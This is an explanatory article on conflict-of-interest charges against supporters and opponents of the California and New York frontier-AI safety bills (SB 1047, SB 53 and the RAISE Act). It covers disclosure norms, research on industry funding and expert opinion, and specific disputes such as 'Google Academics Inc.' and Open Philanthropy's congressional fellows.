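# Conflict-of-interest charges against academic and industry opponents of AI safety bills

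## What a conflict-of-interest charge claims, and what the bills would have done

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The other two became law. AI companies, venture capital firms, university researchers and advocacy groups argued over the bills in letters, opinion articles and testimony. Several prominent opponents had financial ties to companies or investors with a stake in the outcome, and some of them gave only an academic title when they stated their opposition. Critics called this a conflict of interest. Opponents made similar charges against AI safety advocates and their funders.

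### What the charge claims

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In a 2009 report published by the National Academies, a committee of the Institute of Medicine described it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For an expert who writes about a bill, the primary interest is to give readers an honest judgement of what the bill would do. Secondary interests include much more than money. Columbia University's teaching page *Conflict of Interest* quotes the same report on the desire for professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. On that wording, a researcher whose reputation rests on warnings about AI has a secondary interest, as does one who owns shares in an AI company.

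A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could affect a judgement that others rely on. The conflict exists even if that interest influences no one, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *conflict of interest*. The University of New Mexico tells its staff that a finding of conflict does not imply unethical behaviour.

There are several ways to deal with a conflict of interest. Disclosure means stating the tie alongside the opinion, so that readers can weigh it. Divestment means giving up the financial stake. Recusal means stepping aside from the decision or role. A professor with shares in an AI company who wants to write against a bill could disclose the shares in the article, sell them, or leave the article to somebody else.

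Critics tend to combine three accusations that need different evidence. The mildest is that a tie exists, which a company filing or an established news report can settle. A more serious accusation is that the person hid the tie. Checking what was published with the opinion piece can show that the tie was left out, but "hid" may still be too strong. An editor may have cut the disclosure, or newspapers may have covered the writer's company months earlier, making the tie public even though the piece didn't mention it. The most serious accusation is that the tie changed the person's view. Outsiders almost never have evidence for this. Someone who already thinks AI is safe and valuable is more likely both to found an AI company and to oppose an AI safety bill, so the opinion may well have come before the tie.

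### What the three bills required

Whether a tie to a company matters depends on what a bill would have cost or earned that company. The table gives the final versions of three bills: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024); SB 53 as enacted, from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation; and the amended RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. All three use a threshold of computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data.

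| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost; fine-tuned versions from 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | More than 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | Same as SB 53 |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
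| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Largest civil penalty on a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 went furthest. It would have required a developer to be able to shut a covered model down completely, publish a redacted safety protocol, and test the model before release. It would have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous conduct, or similarly grave harm. California's attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have carried penalties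 of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm done by AI systems. The civil penalty applies only to large developers. A young company with little revenue that trains an enormous model on investors' money must still publish a basic report and report incidents, but it is not subject to the penalty. SB 1047 had no such revenue test, so the founder of a well-funded startup had more reason to worry about SB 1047 than about SB 53.

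New York's law ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version she first signed covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Those models included some that had cost as little as $5 million, if a developer had trained them on a larger model's output. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

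These changes matter for judging anyone's stake, because people took positions on the text as it stood at the time. SB 1047 is the clearest case. The March 2024 draft set no minimum cost, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That draft also covered any model that could be expected to match the performance of one above the computing threshold, and it required developers to certify safety under penalty of perjury. A startup founder who objected that spring could reasonably fear that a cheaper model would one day be covered. By August the bill had a $100 million floor and no perjury penalty.

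### Who stood to gain or lose

The companies directly covered are the easiest to identify, and they did not all take the same side. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the amendments the company wanted. The bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut such customers off. These owners would have faced comparatively small penalties of $50,000 for a first violation and no more than $10 million in total for related ones.

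Far more companies build products on models that somebody else has trained. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that these companies are not "frontier developers" under the amended RAISE Act, even if they host the model themselves. SB 1047 also exempted them unless they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Their founders still said the bill would hurt them. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, their concern was about open models, which anyone may download and adapt for free. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing such models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them, and startups that depend on free models would then have to pay for something else. Supporters answered that the bill did not cover the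 vast majority of startups. Both claims can be true, since a startup exempt from the bill could still have to pay more if free models became unavailable.

A smaller effect comes through contracts. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, advised New York businesses that the law would affect most of them only through checks on their suppliers. SB 1047 would also have helped such companies by voiding any contract term that tried to shift a developer's liability under the bill onto customers. A founder who built on other people's models therefore stood both to gain and to lose from the bill, and the size of that stake depended on how likely one thought open models were to disappear.

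An investor's stake in a bill depends on its portfolio. A fund might own part of a covered developer, part of a startup that pays that developer for access, and part of a rival that gives its models away. The incubator Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, joined more than 130 founders in a letter against SB 1047, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill. Future laws may matter more to investors than the current one. The legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The RAISE Act requires a privately held large developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. An adviser who owns half a percent would not be on the list, and a filing with a state office does not disclose a stake to readers of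 an opinion article.

SB 1047's yearly audits would have created customers for anyone who tests or certifies AI models. Someone who owned part of an auditing firm and spoke for the bill therefore had the same kind of conflict as someone who owned part of an AI developer and spoke against it. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give what a California State Assembly committee analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits, and New York's final text dropped them too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315, in force from the start of 2027, does require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

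Universities' interests are harder to determine. SB 1047 and SB 53 both provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academic researchers and startups, preferably inside the University of California, but only if the legislature later funded it. New York's amended law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. On their text alone, these bills posed little risk to universities and might have benefited them. But donations or memberships that link a university to AI companies can give it a reason to oppose such bills. This is an institutional conflict of interest, which arises from an organisation's funding rather than a professor's own holdings.

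### What disclosure rules ask

Medical journals have the most developed rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote a standard form that its member journals require authors to use, according to ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. The publisher Longwoods' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, which reproduces the form's wording, lists employment, consultancies, shares and share options, fees, patents and paid expert testimony as financial relationships. The form covers the past 36 months, but support for the work itself must be declared however old it is. Authors are to read "interest" broadly. The neurology journal ACNR's *Author Disclosure* gives the form's example, in which someone writing about how common high blood pressure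 is should declare every relationship with a maker of blood-pressure drugs, including drugs that the article never mentions. By analogy, someone writing about an AI bill would declare every relationship with an AI company, whether or not the article names the company.

Economists and machine-learning researchers have lighter disclosure rules. The American Economic Association asks authors who submit to its journals to name each interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more over the past three years, and to list relevant positions, including unpaid ones. An interested party is one with a financial, ideological or political stake. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state who funded the paper and to disclose competing financial interests outside it. Newspapers make their own rules. Under The New York Times's ethics handbook, freelance contributors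 must meet staff standards as far as possible, and their contracts require them to avoid conflicts of interest.

Hardly any of these rules apply to a computer scientist who writes against a bill in a magazine. The medical editors' form covers submissions to journals that use it, and the NeurIPS statement covers NeurIPS papers. The economists' association has the closest policy, but it covers only economists, and it urges rather than requires them to follow the same principles in opinion pieces and testimony to legislatures. That leaves the magazine's own policy, if it has one. An open letter usually has no editor, so the organisers decide what appears next to each name, which is normally a title and an institution. They could add a few more words, as Wiener's office did in a release that quoted one supporter of SB 53 as chief executive of his AI company and noted that a Berkeley researcher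 spoke in a personal capacity.

Conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for people who make decisions than for people who argue a position. The medical editors ask authors to disclose, but they tell reviewers and editors to step aside where a relationship could bias them. SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for two academics and one member of the AI industry, to approve regulations under the bill. Members would have been barred from holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated, both when appointed and afterwards. A candidate with shares in a covered developer would have had to divest them rather than just disclose them.

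With no common rule for opinion articles and open letters, a fair comparison needs a standard that does not depend on where someone published or which side they took. Four questions supply one:

1. Was there a tie?
2. Could the bill change its value?
3. Was it stated beside the opinion?
4. What was done about it?

The second question has to be answered using the version of the bill that existed on the day the person spoke. Answering yes to the first two questions establishes that the person had a conflict of interest, but nothing worse. The questions don't cover whether the person's opinion was sincere, because there is seldom enough evidence to tell.

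### What a tie does to an argument, and to testimony

A financial tie does not refute an argument. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that SB 1047's shutdown duty would discourage people from building on models that might be shut down, as Kohler reports. Anyone can check this claim against the bill. The duty covered the developer's own models and any derivatives the developer controlled, which on a plain reading excludes a copy that a startup has downloaded and runs itself. A startup that uses the model through the developer's servers would lose access in a shutdown. Li's argument is therefore stronger for startups that rely on the developer's servers than for those that run their own copies, and a reader can assess it without knowing about her finances.

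Testimony is different because most readers of an opinion article cannot judge how a liability rule will affect AI research, so they rely in part on the fact that an expert opposes the bill. How much weight they should give that fact depends on how likely the expert was to oppose the bill regardless of its merits.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks a bill is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. An expert without a tie opposes 80% of harmful bills and 30% of harmless ones. Given 100 bills of each kind, this expert would oppose 110, of which 80 are harmful, so the expert's opposition should raise the reader's estimate that the bill is harmful from 50% to about 73%. An expert with a tie opposes 90% of harmful bills and 70% of harmless ones, so that expert's opposition should still raise the estimate, but only to about 56% (90 of 160).

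If the expert does not disclose the tie, the reader moves to 73% when only 56% is warranted. Nondisclosure also harms experts who have no tie. Suppose half of all experts have a tie and the reader cannot tell which half. The average probabilities of opposition are then 0.85 and 0.5, so opposition from any expert justifies only about 63%.

The arithmetic is the same for supporters. Someone who would profit from a bill, for instance through an auditing firm, might support good bills with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.7. Their support should raise a reader's confidence that the bill is good from 50% to 56%. If someone without a tie supports good bills with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, their support should raise it to 73%.

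Statements against interest count for more. If the tied opponent from the first example has to take a side, he or she supports 10 of the 100 harmful bills and 30 of the 100 harmless ones, so support from this person raises the chance that a bill is harmless from 50% to 75%. The same person's opposition moved the reader by only six points. (An untied expert's support would give 78% on these figures, so going against one's interest does not automatically beat having none. If the tied expert opposed 95 of the harmful bills instead of 90, support would give 86%.)

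All of this assumes that we know which position serves the speaker's interest, which is often disputed. Anthropic supported SB 1047 even though it would have borne the bill's costs, which looks like a statement against interest. Someone who suspects regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage, would answer that heavy duties hurt smaller rivals more, so the support was self-serving. The calculation cannot settle that disagreement, which depends on how the bill would have affected Anthropic and its competitors.

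## Before 2024: what research showed about industry money and expert opinion

Long before the fight over SB 1047, medical researchers had measured how often experts with industry money reach conclusions that favor the industry. Computer scientists later counted how many of their colleagues had received industry money. Neither group studied positions on AI bills, so their figures apply to that debate only by analogy.

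### Drug trials and treatment guidelines

The best-known evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

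Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

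Poor methods don't explain the gap, since sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants from knowing who receives the treatment. But their written conclusions agreed with their results less often (relative risk 0.83, from six papers). That finding matters most for a debate about legislation, because opinion articles consist almost entirely of conclusions. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* lists subtler routes to bias: researchers with conflicts more often chose comparison treatments that would make the product look good, reported only some outcomes, or finished a trial and never published it. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since companies have little reason to pay for large trials of drugs that already look like failures.

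The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments without industry funding showed larger benefits from statins, which lower cholesterol, than industry-funded ones did. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 without industry funding, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

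A trial also differs from an article about a bill in that the sponsor usually pays for the trial itself, and others can check its measurements. Someone who writes about a bill is making a forecast, and any tie is usually to a company that did not commission the article. Treatment guidelines, in which panels of doctors recommend what other doctors should do, are a closer comparison, but the evidence there is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that put the relative risk of a favourable recommendation at 1.26 where conflicts existed, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.69, which is consistent with either a large effect or none.

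Clinical guideline authors often fail to disclose their ties to industry. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* covered 45 Danish guidelines with 254 authors. In that study, 135 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline disclosed any. Just 10 of the 135 held shares, while most had worked for companies as consultants, advisers, employees or speakers. A founder's shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a speaking fee, and their value depends on the company's future, so medicine may be a poor guide to how much financial ties affect expert opinion in AI.

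Still, the Cochrane figure from medicine gives a rough check on how much a reader should discount a tied expert's opposition. In the invented example above, opposition from an expert without a tie raised a reader's confidence that a bill was harmful from 50% to about 73%. Suppose a tie makes opposition 1.34 times as common overall. If all the extra opposition falls on harmless bills, a tied expert's opposition should raise the reader's confidence only to about 54%. If as much of it as possible falls on harmful bills, the reader's confidence should rise to about 68%. The discount could therefore be small or nearly total, and the Cochrane figure cannot narrow that range.

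### How many computer scientists have ties

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point won a grant or award from one of those companies. When they also counted company money for doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job with the companies, including internships and consulting, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie. Among professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 32 of 33 had one.

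These percentages exclude professors who had put too little information online, which removed 118 from the direct-funding figure. That share would be 29% if none of the 118 had received company money and 73% if all of them had. Professors with awards may also be more eager to list their funding, which would inflate the 52% figure.

Unlike the medical editors' form, the count has no time limit, so a summer internship twenty years ago counts the same as a current grant. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed in the paper that he had once interned at Google, so he would count as having a tie. A professor who owned shares in her own startup but had never taken anything from the 14 companies would not. The study covers only the first of the four disclosure questions, whether there was a tie, and it includes ties such as a grant already spent, whose value does not change when a legislature passes a bill.

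The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists to testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Litigation later exposed the tobacco industry's internal documents. The Abdallas had no such documents for technology companies, and they wrote that they could not prove any intention to influence academia. Their figures show little sign that companies singled out ethicists: 58% of professors who worked on AI ethics had direct company funding, the same share as among those who worked on AI in general. In a smaller part of the study, closer to public argument, they examined 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* and found that 10 had at least one author with a past or present tie to a technology company.

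Newer counts cover far more papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) classified the affiliations printed on 58,687 papers about language processing, the field that produced chatbots. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for companies in the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) studied a neighbouring field but also checked what authors had disclosed.

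| Count | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | A grant or award from 14 companies, at any time | 52% of professors with known funding |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | The same, plus graduate funding or any past job | 84% of professors with known funding |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | An author with a company affiliation | 28% of papers since 2000; over a third in 2024 |
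| Gnewuch and Ruas | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 11% of papers in 2020; 9% in 2022 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | An author's funding, joint work or job with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the past three to five years | 49% of 295 papers |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation listed on a paper as a conflict, without claiming that it did any harm. They would miss a professor who consults for a company but lists only a university. Authors can also leave funders out of their acknowledgements, so Gnewuch and Ruas call their figure a lower bound. Their data stop in 2022, before most of the current investment in AI.

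The social media study provides the most evidence on disclosure. It found that 49% of the papers had industry ties, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that fell within the journal's time limit for disclosure. Not all of these omissions were clear breaches of the journals' rules. The most common tie was earlier joint work with a company's employees, and an author might honestly not think of a past co-author as a competing interest.

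The researchers probably also missed many ties. They compared public records with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, and the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Shares, board seats and private consulting seldom leave a public trace. Critics later raised these kinds of ties against opponents of AI bills, and nobody can estimate how common they are from such counts.

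### The dispute over "Google Academics Inc."

On 11 July 2017 Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit watchdog, released *Google Academics, Inc*, which listed 329 research papers on policy questions of interest to Google. Because the report named people, its description of all the papers as "in some way funded" by the company amounted to an accusation against them. The list included papers by people who had received nothing themselves but whose institution or co-author had taken Google's money, and by people who had once held a Google fellowship.

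Several of the academics complained within days. In Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, dated 14 July, the accusers answered them by name and conceded some of the points:

- Annemarie Bridy was an unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre that Google supported. The campaign removed her papers.
- Dan Pemstein had disclosed his Google funding in full, although the database indicated otherwise. The campaign promised a correction.
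- Nicolo Zingales had also disclosed Google's support in one paper, and had published another before his Google fellowship began. The campaign corrected the first entry and deleted the second.
- James Losey held his fellowship in 2014, three years after the paper in question. The campaign stopped listing him as a funded author but kept the paper, because a co-author had held a fellowship in 2008.

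The errors about Pemstein and Zingales were the most damaging kind. Both had taken money from Google, but the campaign wrongly told the public that they had failed to disclose it, which anyone could have checked by reading the papers.

Other objections were about what should count as Google funding. Aaron Perzanowski said he had never received any money from Google. The campaign agreed but kept his papers because it had listed his co-author, not him, as the funded party. Barbara van Schewick worked at the same Stanford centre as Bridy, and the centre had received $2 million from Google. Stanford replied that none of the centre's money paid for her work. The campaign answered that a dollar from Google frees another dollar elsewhere in the university. That argument better supports a claim about Stanford's institutional conflict than one about van Schewick's own interests. A similar question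 came up in New York in 2025 about universities that belonged to the AI Alliance, an industry coalition.

Fortune (2017) reported that Google called the report "highly misleading" and said it requires the academics it funds to disclose the money. Google added in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* that many of the listed academics had criticised it heavily. It also accused the campaign of refusing to name its own corporate funders. The one known funder was Oracle, a rival then fighting Google in court over copyright. Fortune had reported Oracle's backing the year before.

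Oracle could gain from a report that embarrassed Google, and by the campaign's own standard readers should have known about Oracle's money. The campaign argued in its reply that policy papers should disclose current and past funding from companies with a stake, however small the sum, but it didn't mention Oracle. Neither company's money makes any of the database entries or papers wrong.

It does quote a disclosure that the campaign considered a model. In a 2009 paper on the settlement over Google's book-scanning project, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told readers that Google had paid him to represent it in that case and that his wife worked at the company, "so I am not an unbiased observer."

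### Whether disclosure helps the reader

A sentence like Lemley's gives readers the facts they need, but readers may not use those facts well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One participant estimated the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for an accurate answer. An adviser, who had a better view of the jar, sent a recommendation. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

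Advisers with a conflict of interest gave more inflated advice when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser may feel exaggeration is more acceptable because the listener has been warned and can look after himself. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice also has a strategic reason to inflate it further. Estimators generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should have.

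Disclosure improves the estimate only if the estimator's extra discount is larger than the adviser's extra exaggeration. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict recommends $24, and the estimator accepts it and ends up $4 too high. After disclosure, the adviser recommends $30. The estimator is now wary and subtracts $4, but the resulting estimate of $26 is $6 too high.

A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it explicitly contrasted with unbiased advice. Other experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. People who learn of an adviser's conflict may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing looks like an accusation of corruption. But when advisers could turn down the conflict in advance, more of them did so if they had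 to disclose it.

Most field evidence comes from laws requiring drug companies to report what they pay doctors, and it is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that such a law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law barely changed average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

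The coin experiment probably overstates the danger for opinion articles. An adviser can add $6 to an estimate of a jar's value without consequence, but a professor who exaggerates what a bill requires can expect someone to quote the bill's text in reply. Readers of a public debate can also find the other side's article, which is roughly the remedy from 2011, though the other side may have ties too. None of these experiments supports keeping ties secret. Cain said that he and his colleagues were not calling transparency "a bad thing", according to iMediaEthics' *Do Disclosures of Conflicts of Interest Make Matters Worse?*.

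### The selection problem

When the Google list appeared, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan joked that he didn't know a single computer scientist without Google funding and asked how to submit all his papers. The data partly support the joke. Only 21% of authors in the social media study had a tie, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with three or more papers in the leading journals were likely to have one, and those with six or more almost always did. Nobody knows whether the ties or the prominence came first. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company data and money may help researchers become prominent.

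Companies can also influence a debate without changing any researcher's mind. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already hold convenient views and does not interfere with their work. If 100 researchers split evenly on a bill and wrote one article each, readers would see 50 articles on each side. If a company funded 20 of the opponents, and they used the money to write three articles each, readers would see 90 articles against the bill and 50 for it. Every author would be sincere, and even full disclosure would not tell readers that the researchers were evenly split. A foundation that gives grants to researchers already worried about AI selects in the same way.

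Legislators would lose useful expertise if they excluded everyone with an industry tie. Much of what they need to know about an AI bill, such as what safety testing costs or how a developer would shut a model down, is easiest to learn inside a company or with its cooperation. The Abdallas, who would like AI ethics research to be financially independent of the industry, concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. Of the 33 AI ethics professors whose histories they could establish, only one had no tie of any kind, past or present. A narrower test, such as whether the person now holds something whose value the bill could change, would presumably exclude far fewer, but the Abdallas' data cannot show how many.

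Dates can sometimes show whether a company funded experts who already agreed with it or changed their views. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same comparison can be made for opinions about regulation. If a professor argued against liability for AI developers in 2019 and first took company money in 2023, the money did not cause the opinion, though it may make the professor slower to give it up.

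## 2023 to July 2024: charges against supporters of regulation, and one divestment

In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, critics accused supporters of AI regulation of self-interest. Those accused included the heads of three AI companies and a foundation that paid the salaries of advisers in Congress. In July 2024, Dan Hendrycks, a backer of SB 1047, faced a similar charge over a company he had co-founded, and he decided to give up his stake in it.

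### The charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused three rivals of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. His post on X, which DailyAI reproduced, named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He added that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had warned about the dangers of AI, were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. That accusation is milder because it doesn't suggest that Hinton or Bengio stood to gain anything.

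The best evidence for the charge was Altman's own request for licences. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that he had urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Large companies already have the lawyers and security staff that a licence application would require, while a startup would have to hire them. Altman told lawmakers in May 2023 that he didn't want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects, but he added, "We still need them to comply with things," Fortune (2023) reported. Another OpenAI leader said that competition was still a stronger reason than safety for keeping the company's models closed. That remark shows a commercial reason for OpenAI's secrecy, but it doesn't show that the company lobbied to close anyone else's models.

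Anthropic fits the charge less well. Politico reported that one of its founders, Jack Clark, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In the same article, Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, answered the charge more generally. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources and so give an advantage to startups, which build less dangerous systems. Whether he was right depends on which developers a law covers. A licence requirement for every developer would match what LeCun feared, while SB 1047's final $100 million threshold is closer to what Levine described.

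LeCun had an interest too. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that Meta relied on open models such as LLaMA. Rules that discouraged open models would therefore have hurt his employer. The part of his post that DailyAI quoted doesn't mention this, but his job was public and news reports about the charge included it. By December, Fortune (2023) was describing a dispute between companies, with Meta and IBM on one side and Google and Microsoft on the other. Investors, including Marc Andreessen of a16z, also made the capture charge. Each side could point to the other's financial interest, but that didn't settle what a particular rule would do.

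OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, argued that this proved the capture theory wrong. The companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect to profit from that bill, but it doesn't settle whether they wanted a different law, such as federal licensing, that would have protected them.

The blog also looked at share prices after the veto, when Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33% the day before. If investors had expected the law to cut a company's value by 3%, the veto should have raised its shares by about 1%, and if they had expected the law to entrench the company, the veto should have lowered them. Share prices showed no sign of a large effect in either direction. But an effect of one or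 two per cent would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily price changes, and the test can't detect harm to startups that have no listed shares.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when the same three executives published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics feared a complex certification process would entrench the largest companies, because startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to complete.

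### Congressional fellows and Open Philanthropy

On 13 October 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon about a less direct kind of influence. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellowships in government offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the programme. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the institute trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years.

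Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies, and that fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Bordelon also set out links between the foundation and two AI companies:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. A year earlier, Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.
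- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", and that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

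Open Philanthropy and Horizon disputed most of this. Levine said the OpenAI grant had bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He also said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The offices of Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions.

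The evidence for a conflict is strongest for Moskovitz, who held a stake in a company that a licensing law would affect. It is weaker for people further removed from him. A fellow in a Senate office owned none of that stake and received a salary from a non-profit that a foundation had funded. The fellow might well want to please that foundation or later work for another of its grantees. That is a real secondary interest, but Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staffers goes further than the evidence for most of them.

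Horizon's website listed its fellows and where they worked, and Bordelon drew on it. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence, which is hard to reconcile with a public list. But a lobbyist who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had to follow several links to get from the fellow to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Both organisations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, yet Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it added that they didn't need to hold any particular worldview.

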